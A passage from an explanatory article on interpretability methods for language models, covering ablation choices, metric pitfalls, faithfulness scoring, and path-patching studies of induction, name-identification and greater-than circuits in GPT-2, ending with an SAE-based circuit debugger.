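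Resampling gives the most control, since the experimenter chooses what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Values from an Italian version of the sentence reveal where the model stores the language, while values from "The Louvre is in" reveal where it handles the landmark. (Cluster resampling, which a later section covers, narrows the pool of inputs that can supply the values.)

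Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that resampling and zeroing can give different circuits even when the whole algorithm is known. They studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only token positions from the input to an attention head. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling the edge changes nothing and it looks unnecessary, whereas zeroing it removes the positions and makes it look essential. Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

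A mismatch in replacement values had already caused a misunderstanding. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three automated search methods, and all three seemed to miss edges of the true circuit. But the methods used resampling, while the "true" circuit was the one required under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the resampling circuit instead. All three recovered it perfectly.

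A constant replacement can also do damage of its own, which the experimenter may mistake for the part's importance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed using the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, describes how to find this constant in practice by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

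### Values that later layers don't normally receive

The head in the example never outputs (0, 0), since its first value is always 10 or −10. Later layers were not trained on such an input, so their response to it may have little to do with how the model normally works. Replacing the output with its mean can cause the same problem. If the head also wrote +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, the mean of those values would be about 0, which represents neither even nor odd.

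Resampling at least uses values that the head really produces, though their combination with values from the other run may be new. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that, with enough patches of this kind, some will land outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

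Leaving the natural region is harmless if the next layer's weights cancel the difference, because the layer's output then stays the same. It is dangerous if the patch activates a pathway that no natural input uses, a case Grant and colleagues constructed in small synthetic networks. The output may then change exactly as the hypothesis predicts, but because of that pathway rather than the mechanism the hypothesis describes.

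In 2023, Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem with Gaussian noise. They worked with sentences like the one about Mary and John, and either swapped the repeated name for the other name or added noise to its embedding. On the original sentences, the heads that copy names gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the name preserved this pattern but reversed the roles of the two names. Under noise, the average weights were 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise had disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing the information it uses.

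The disruption also made the model's behaviour harder to restore. Restoring the outputs of the heads that direct the copying heads brought back the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only 49% of it after noise. In a separate factual recall test on the larger GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), noise produced a clear peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16. Replacing the sentence's subject with a similar one produced a peak only a fifth to a half as high. Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens whenever a suitable substitute exists.

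### Replacing a number with another number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran a direct comparison on GPT-2 small. Their prompts were "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model usually continues with a second number, as in "40-50", and it seems to favour round numbers and ones somewhat larger than N. They wanted to find the attention heads that use the value of N to make this prediction.

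One study tested each of the 144 heads separately, treating only the paths through that head as unimportant. The counterfactual was the same prompt with a different number, and the score was the mean KL divergence from the original predictions over 100 pairs. The study then repeated the test with Gaussian noise on the number's embedding, which picked out more heads than path patching did.

Heads 5.6 and 6.1 were among the heads that stood out under noise (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). Without intervention, the model gives an 88.1% probability to a numerical completion.

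| Head | Chance of a number, noised input | Chance of a number, another number patched in | KL, noised input | KL, another number patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% | 2.328 | 3.108 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these two heads help detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can make the token unrecognisable, so the heads stop providing that signal and the model becomes less likely to continue with a number. Patching in 73 for 40 leaves the signal unchanged, because both are numbers. A head that only detects the presence of a number therefore has almost the same output in both runs, and the second test excludes it. A head that passes on the value of N has a different output, so the test keeps it.

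The KL divergences fit this account. KL can be split into a part for whether the completion is a number, a part for which number it is, and a remainder for the other words. When the input to head 5.6 is noised, the part for which number it is makes up only about a fifth of the KL. When another number is patched in, it makes up nearly two thirds. So the head seems to have a small effect on the choice of number too.

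The results for all heads together are a useful check because information about N can reach the hyphen's position only through attention. Patching every head should therefore give the model's ordinary prediction for the other number, which explains why the chance of a numerical completion is exactly the baseline 88.1% even though the KL is larger than under noise.

The noise result can still be right, depending on how the behaviour is defined. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 belong in the explanation if the behaviour is "continue with a number", but mostly don't if it is "choose a number that suits N". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also caution that without a known right answer, nobody can say for certain which set of heads is closer to the real mechanism.

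### What each metric counts as a change

The usual metrics can disagree about the same intervention. Besides the logit difference and KL divergence, some experiments use the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token and so depends on that probability alone. Return to the model with a vocabulary of three tokens, where "Mary" is correct:

| Result of the intervention | Mary / John / the | Logit difference | Loss | KL from original |
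|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 2.08 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Both names lose to "the" | 0.40 / 0.05 / 0.55 | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| John gains from "the" | 0.80 / 0.19 / 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Mary gains from both | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The logit difference again doesn't measure the probability that both names lose to "the", and the loss doesn't measure the probability that moves from "the" to John. KL measures every change in the output distribution, but not whether the change makes the prediction better or worse.

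Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues included the loss in some of their experiments because they hoped it would take fewer paths to explain than the full distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference for exploring a model. Each part of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, which changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever its value was before. The change in probability, however, depends on the starting value. Adding 2 to the logit of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%, so a part can look important or useless depending on what the rest of the model has already done.

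The logit difference can also give false positives. Denoising starts from a counterfactual run in which the model assigns the wrong name a high probability. A patch that simply damages the model makes all its predictions less confident, which lowers the wrong name's logit and raises the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the correct and wrong names separately.

Measuring probability can also miss heads that lower the right answer's logit. GPT-2 small has two such heads, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them, head 11.10, with this metric. After the name swap, the right name's probability was only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of 0.027, and head 11.10 caused a drop of 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated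 ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they detected neither head, though they still detected both using the logit difference.

KL divergence can also fail because of rounding. If two distributions differ by a small fraction $\delta$, their KL divergence is only about $\delta^2$, but standard formulas compute it by adding and subtracting much larger terms. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error is around $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so any smaller divergence is mostly noise and can come out negative. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found errors of this kind in 19–59% of the edge scores from circuit analyses of GPT-2 models. A more careful formula nearly eliminated these errors. The scores of the weakest edges are the most vulnerable to rounding, which matters when an experimenter keeps every edge above a very low threshold.

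*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL divergences for a 160-million-parameter model, because some token probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Its main results use differences in logits or probabilities instead, though the KL experiments led to similar conclusions.

### Averages that hide errors

Most experiments report one number for many inputs, and that number depends on whether the experimenter averages the losses before or after measuring the size of the change. Suppose patching raises the loss by 1 on half the sentences and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Comparing the average loss before and after patching gives a change of zero, so a hypothesis that is wrong on every sentence looks perfect. The average unexplained effect instead averages the size of the change on each sentence, which here is 1.

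Experimenters sometimes want effects to cancel out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Some parts of the model might favour an animal because its name is common. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, this bias helps as often as it hurts and cancels out, leaving the effect of the parts that store facts about animals. But averaging first removes every error that balances out, including those the experimenter would have wanted to know about.

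A percentage score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and a circuit gives 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating each percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the circuit of Wang and colleagues. On a few sentences, the percentage of the logit difference recovered was in the tens of thousands.

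When replacing the whole input makes the loss very large, a less extreme baseline gives a more realistic proportion explained. For example, on a task with four possible answers, a model might normally have a loss of 0.1, rising to 10 when it receives an unrelated input. A hypothesis that raises the loss to 1.1 leaves 1 unit of that 9.9-unit increase unexplained, so it scores 90%. But guessing evenly among the four answers would give a loss of only 1.39. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using that loss as the baseline, which lowers the hypothesis's score to 22%.

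### How far faithfulness scores move

To compute a faithfulness score, the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour is left, so the score depends on all these choices. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then rescored three published circuits under different methods.

Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit for the sentences about Mary and John kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They had ablated whole heads with mean values, and had kept each circuit head only at the token positions where they thought it mattered. Changing one detail at a time moved the score:

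- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. With edges and specific token positions, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues actually claimed, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for edges the difference wasn't statistically significant.
- Ignoring token positions, so that a head was either in the circuit everywhere or out of it everywhere, lowered the score.
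- Computing the mean from more sentences raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the correct one. A score above 100% is also a poor result, because the circuit exaggerates the behaviour it is supposed to reproduce.

The type of ablation also changes the baseline, which is the fully ablated model's score. In a task where a 2.8-billion-parameter model must output an athlete's sport out of three, mean-ablating the whole model leaves about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model leaves 0%, because the counterfactual athlete always plays a different sport, which the model then outputs. Many recent studies, including that of Arora and colleagues, subtract the fully ablated model's score from both the circuit's and the original model's before dividing. This puts the ablated model at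 0 and the original at 1, but scores under different types of ablation still aren't comparable.

Later work found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes using resampling to find circuits that complete the documentation of a Python function. When mean values replaced the resampled ones, accuracy fell to zero for one such circuit in Gemma 3 1B and another in Llama 3.2 3B, but one in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92.

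High scores under zero ablation can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models adapt to languages with little training data, compared a proposed circuit with other sets of heads. On several languages, one of the comparison sets kept more of the model's accuracy than the circuit did when the remaining heads were zeroed, yet removing that set did far less harm than removing the circuit. Zeroing the remaining heads may have improved accuracy by removing some that interfered with the task.

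But results don't always depend on the type of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing a group of heads made it go back to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each example. Agreement across ablation methods is much stronger evidence than a high score under one method.

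Researchers also disagree about which replacement is best for testing a finished circuit. Mean ablation is the easier test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that a stricter test based on resampling was much harder to pass in early experiments, but still defends mean ablation, partly because the resulting circuits omit fewer relevant parts than those found with activation patching.

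### Certifying a whole range of replacements

Trying several replacements still leaves infinitely many untested. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose proving that a circuit works for every replacement in a continuous range. Write $f_G(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ for the output when the parts outside circuit $C$ take the values $\alpha$. The circuit is *patching-robust* if

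$$\| f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_G(x) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}(Z).$$

Here $\delta$ is the error the experimenter will accept, $Z$ is a continuous set of inputs, and $\mathcal{H}(Z)$ contains all the values that the parts outside the circuit take for inputs in $Z$.

To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network. The first copy runs on an input $z$, which can be anything in $Z$. The second runs on $x$ but takes the values of its non-circuit parts from the first. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, then tries to prove that the error never exceeds $\delta$. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and go through its parts one by one, removing each if the proof still succeeds without it.

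They tested this on four image networks, and also checked how many of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the same condition:

| Network's task | Parts | Zero-ablation circuits that pass | Mean-ablation circuits that pass | Average size of certified circuit | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 | 57% | 63% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 58% | 56% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
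| Traffic signs | 48 | 38% | 41% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 46% | 33% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |

About half of the ordinary circuits, or somewhat more, fail for some replacement that their own test did not include. This estimate excludes the cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of cases for the photographs. The certified circuits all pass by construction, and they are about as small as the ordinary ones, which took less than a second to find.

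The guarantee holds only for the range $Z$, which in these experiments contains slightly altered versions of the image $x$. For the digits, each pixel can change by at most 0.01, so the replacement values stay close to the originals and keep much of the information that resampling from another image would remove. When Hadad and colleagues widened the range to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 17 parts to 23, and only about 1% of the zero- and mean-ablation circuits passed. For the photographs, the certified circuit keeps 66 of 72 parts, so it hardly simplifies the network.

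None of the four networks is a transformer. Verifiers can give exact answers for piecewise-linear networks, but the softmax in an attention head isn't piecewise linear, so they would have to rely on looser bounds. GPT-2 small also has 144 heads, twice as many parts as the largest network tested, and over 100 million parameters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. That protects against an unlucky choice of examples but doesn't cover the choice of replacement values.

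## What did path patching find among the attention heads of small models?

Researchers used path patching early on to test an explanation of *induction* that they already had good reason to believe. Induction is the tendency of language models to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 might continue with "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability.

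### The textbook account of induction

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues explained induction with two attention heads that work in sequence, though they noted that more complex mechanisms were possible. In the example:

1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "athan", it adds a vector to the residual stream recording that the previous token was "N".
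2. An *induction head* in a later layer computes its query from the second "N", and its key at "athan" from the vector that the previous-token head left there. The two match, so the head attends from the second "N" to "athan".
3. The induction head copies "athan" to the position of the second "N", which raises its logit as the next token.

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour of real induction heads this account explains. They used a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads, from their attention patterns. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts held out from training, taken from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

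Under each hypothesis, some inputs to the two induction heads are unimportant. The researchers replaced only those inputs and measured the absolute change in the loss at every token. Testing the claim that the two heads don't matter at all changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, and a hypothesis that does no better than this scores 0%.

According to the textbook account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it attends to, and its key only on the previous-token head. When the researchers tested each claim separately, leaving the other two inputs intact, the query claim scored 48.7%, the value claim 64.1% and the key claim 53.3%. Tested together, the three claims scored 28.2%. The account therefore failed to explain nearly three quarters of what these heads do, even in a model small enough that one might have expected it to explain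 everything.

### Adding paths until the score rose

The researchers then added paths in three rounds:

| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | | 28.2% |
| Positional | First-layer heads that pass on the same token the account already uses | 48.6% |
| Long | Matching on the last three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Final | The token itself as an input to the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

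The positional paths are the least surprising addition, because several first-layer heads attend heavily to their own position, where their output is just a transformed copy of the current token. The induction heads can learn to use both that copy and the original. Including these paths raised the value's score to 86.2% and the query's to 72.6%. The key's score hardly changed, even though the researchers now let all eight first-layer heads carry the previous token to it. They had excluded everything before that token, so the result suggested that earlier tokens mattered.

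Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens at once, which would let an induction head match longer patterns. For example, if a text has mentioned both "New York Times" and "York Minster", an induction head has to match "New" as well as "York" to reliably copy "Times" rather than "Minster" after the next "New York". Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well.

To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual texts and marked where patching raised or lowered the loss. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model did worse on repeated tokens like "Bat" and "Newport". They suggested that head 1.5 has a second behaviour, which they called *parroting*. It makes the model more likely to predict a token that has already appeared, whatever came just before it.

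Parroting needs a different input from induction. A head can identify "Newport" as a word likely to recur only if its key at "Newport" depends on "Newport" itself. The test followed the textbook account of induction, in which that key depends only on the previous word, so it cut off the information that parroting uses. Restoring that information for head 1.5 added 18.3 percentage points, almost as much as the positional paths had.

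Tests on selected tokens fit this explanation. With the long hypothesis, the reported errors work out to about 76% explained where induction is useful, but only 46% where an uncommon earlier token repeats. (These figures are best used to compare the two groups. For the full dataset, the same comparison uses a baseline of 0.432 instead of 0.702, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Part of the low score therefore came from how the experiment defined the behaviour. Averaging over all tokens in ordinary web text measures everything that heads 1.5 and 1.6 do, including things no account of induction should have to explain. But choosing more suitable data doesn't rescue the textbook account. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an earlier test on a matching model, used only positions where the current token was one for which induction tends to help. The textbook account restored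 just 35% of the loss there. (Causal scrubbing is a more general method, of which path patching is a special case.)

Refinements similar to those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raised this to 62% and then 76%. The score reached 91% when the experimenters also left alone the previous-token head and three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. They then replaced each of those three heads in the queries with a version that always attends to its own position. This more specific hypothesis still restored 86%. The test compared average losses, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones.

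### What became of the two-head story

The simple account is still taught. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model and the mechanism as more complex in larger ones. This fairly describes what two heads *can* do. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model with only one head in each of its two layers on synthetic data, and the two heads learned the textbook mechanism. The induction heads in the 2023 study, which used eight heads per layer and real text, already drew on much more.

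Later studies have mostly made the picture richer:

- *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined small masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Heads in their first layer read the neighbouring token on each side, and the circuit seems to use a window of about five tokens.
- Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. When they ablated the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.
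- He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from another prompt. They called a set of heads sufficient if the model then gave the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. For induction, across ten training runs of the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160m, their search found no sufficient set with fewer than twelve heads.

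### Tracing a name back from the output

Wang and colleagues had no ready-made circuit to test in 2022. They did have a simple procedure that would solve the task: note the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Working backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small, they found 26 heads, which have these roles in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

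| Class | Heads | What led the researchers to them | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Direct effect on the logits | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Direct effect on the logits, in the opposite direction | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Effect on the name movers' queries | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
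| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Effect on the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Effect on the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Effect on the induction heads' keys | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
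| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Direct effect on the logits once the name movers are gone | Mostly copy names when the name movers can't |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They took this to mean that other heads compensate for the removal. However, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that seven of the ten heads they could test were already counteracting the name movers in the intact model.

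The induction heads do an unusual job here. Copying the word that followed the first "John" would be no use, since that word is "went". Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads instead supply the *position* of the first "John", which the S-inhibition heads pass on to the name movers. To test this, they patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences that changed the names, their order or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

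$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t .$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 if the name itself is right, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. With the right name but reversed positions, the formula gives −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), so the model now ranks "John" higher. The position of the repeated name has more than twice as much effect as the name itself.

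The same information seems to come from the heads one step earlier. Giving the induction and duplicate-token heads the wrong positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but keeping the positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

### Three tests of the 26-head circuit

The whole model's mean logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, which gives the circuit a faithfulness score of 87%.

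A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and either one is enough. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful, but if an experimenter removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*. For any set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the difference

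$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads. It was small when they chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class. But when they built $K$ one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09. That happens to be 87% of the original logit difference too, but here a high number is a bad result. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

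The third test, *minimality*, checks that every head is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. With that set removed, removing the head itself always changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but the size of the change varied widely. Removing head 0.1 after the other two duplicate-token heads cut the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to 37% of the original value. Removing backup head 9.0 after its own set cut it from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of just over 1%.

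A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues left out the backup and negative heads and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads, leaving 13 heads. This smaller circuit's gap from the full model was only 0.1, less than the 26-head circuit's. The larger circuit did better when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits failed badly on sets chosen to expose their flaws.

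Their explanation did lead to a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

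### Later checks on the name circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the study, later tested the circuit more strictly. He kept only the proposed paths between heads and gave all other heads a sentence with different names. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when MLPs could still act along those paths, and 22% when only direct connections between the circuit's heads remained. Results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths mattered and were hard to summarise.

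The choice of replacement values explains some of the difference from 87%, since Miller and colleagues used mean values in their edge tests and got scores above 100%. But *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) provides independent evidence for many small contributions. It counted the edges needed for the same task in a fine-tuned model with as many heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small. Of the 32,491 edges, 1,000 were enough for 85% faithfulness, but 90% required 4,000 and 95% required 16,000.

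Other studies have supported or refined parts of the account. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gave a more specific explanation, that these heads make a token less likely if the model is already predicting it and it appears earlier in the text. It also found similar heads in GPT-2 medium. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) removed a small part of the residual stream at the second mention of the subject, where the duplicate-token and induction heads act. This alone reduced GPT-2 small's performance almost to chance. Five other models kept much of their performance unless the experimenters also removed part of the stream at the end of the sentence.

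The same kinds of head recur in other models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) traced them with path patching at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses the original classes to check whether automated search methods find the right parts. But the number of heads that carry the answer varies. When He and colleagues swapped head outputs at the last token, where the name movers and S-inhibition heads act, they needed three heads to change the answer in GPT-2 small and two in each of five copies that other researchers had trained from different random seeds.

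The number of heads needed varied more across ten training runs of Pythia-160m. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and the smallest set found for the last run had five, though all ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate. The number also changed within a single run, from one head to five, while accuracy stayed above 94%. A list of head numbers like the one in the table therefore describes only one trained network, though the procedure those heads carry out seems to be much more general.

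### Greater-than: heads fetch the year, MLPs compare it

Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute but did not study them. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, treated each MLP as a separate node. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Their metric was the total probability of later years minus that of the other years, and the model scored 81.7%.

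For the counterfactual, the researchers changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01. A component that raises the probability of every year after 32 on the original input would then raise it for every year after 01, including many wrong answers, so patching that component produces a large error. Working backwards from the logits, they found that MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most. Those MLPs act at the end of the sentence and have no direct access to the starting year, so they looked for the heads that bring it there. MLP 9 depended on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

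The heads attend to the starting year, and their output favours that year. The MLPs turn this into a comparison. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after it, while MLP 11 favours roughly the next fifty. Path patching also showed that MLP 8 works mainly through later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10 the direct route mattered more, with drops of 56% and 16% respectively.

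Adding up the outputs of the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons gives a rough version of greater-than. No single neuron makes the comparison, because each neuron's output always favours the same years, only more or less strongly, while the right answers change with the starting year.

The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original, when the counterfactual was run through everything outside the circuit, and fell to −36.6% when it was run through the circuit instead. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) later left all the MLPs intact and got 0.768 from the same circuit's heads, so the omitted MLPs seem to explain much of the shortfall.

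The circuit also works on some related prompts. It recovered 88.9% of performance on price ranges, but only 67.8% on a list of increasing years. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the second figure to 90.3%, Hanna and colleagues found. Two of the circuit's heads, 8.8 and 9.1, were enough to recover 73% of the loss in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' number-range experiment. However, GPT-2 small uses the same circuit where it shouldn't. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and calls for the year it started, the model still predicts a later year.

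Later analyses using other methods broadly agree. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also picked out MLP 10 and head 9.1. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) confirmed that MLP 8 is the largest contributor to MLP 9. The heads identified by Hanna and colleagues ranked lower, mostly because the embedding and first-layer parts contribute strongly to everything after them.

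In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) automated path patching and reran it on all three behaviours, as well as on pronouns and Python documentation. They compared its circuits in GPT-2 small with the sets of heads left after pruning those that respond least to the difference between the two inputs. The pruned sets included 86% of the path-patching heads on average but were larger. On the documentation task, the pruned set outperformed the path-patching circuit despite missing some of its heads, so the researchers caution that a circuit found by path patching may not be the only one that works.

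## How is the method applied to sparse autoencoder latents in a tiny GPT-2?

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLPs. In 2025, Peter Lai, Stefan Heimersheim and colleagues instead built circuits from SAE latents, in a language model with only 216,000 parameters. Their prototype, which they call a "debugger", draws a graph of the latents that contribute to the model's next prediction for a given prompt.

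### The model and its five SAEs

The model follows the design of GPT-2 small, with four layers instead of 12, a residual stream of 64 dimensions instead of 768, and about 1/570 as many parameters. Lai and colleagues trained it on Tiny Shakespeare, a file of about a million characters from the plays. Each token is a single character, so the behaviours that can be studied mostly involve spelling and layout, such as predicting a space after "thinks" or an "f" after "The King o".

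There is one SAE on the embeddings and one after each layer. Each SAE represents the 64 numbers at a token position with about ten active latents out of several hundred. Replacing those numbers with the SAE's reconstruction at any one of these sites raises the model's loss by less than 0.05, so the correct character typically keeps at least 95% of its original probability.

Lai and colleagues used JumpReLU SAEs and trained them *end to end*. An ordinary SAE learns to rebuild the activation vector, whereas the end-to-end loss combines a sparsity penalty with the KL divergence between the model's final outputs with and without the SAE. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, implemented this training in its *e2e_sae* library. The latents learn to represent whatever matters for the prediction, even if the rebuilt vector differs quite a bit from the original, and this suits a search for the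 latents behind a prediction. But the rebuilt vector might lead to the right prediction through unusual values in the later layers, and the library offers a variant of the loss that penalises differences there.

### Training the model and the SAEs together

Lai and Heimersheim's *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* (28 January 2025) describes an earlier experiment on a model of the same shape. They trained the model and its SAEs together, instead of fitting the SAEs afterwards as is usual, by adding a reconstruction term and a sparsity term for each SAE to the model's ordinary prediction loss. This pushed the model towards activations that a few latents can describe. They divided the reconstruction term by the size of the activations to stop the model from lowering it by shrinking them.

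They then trained new SAEs on the finished model. If these also did well, that would mean joint training had changed the model's own weights, not only the original SAEs. Across ten pairs of models, each with one trained jointly and one trained normally, the new SAEs generally did less damage to the jointly trained model's predictions at the same L0. The improvement was less reliable at layer 3, where joint training occasionally made the results worse. Joint training did not harm the model's own predictions.

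Better sparsity and reconstruction scores don't guarantee that the latents are easier to understand. Lai and Heimersheim acknowledged that a model could improve both by packing several features into each latent, though they saw no sign of this in the latents they examined. Joint training also takes a lot of compute. Training an SAE first and then adjusting the model slightly to work better with the reconstruction takes less.

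### Choosing the nodes

A node in the debugger is one latent at one token position. With a three-character prompt and ten active latents per position, each SAE starts with about 30 active nodes. The debugger narrows them down as follows:

1. Run the model normally and store its output distribution.
2. At the embeddings, replace the activations with values rebuilt from the SAE's latents. Remove latents one after another for as long as the KL divergence from the stored output stays below a chosen threshold.
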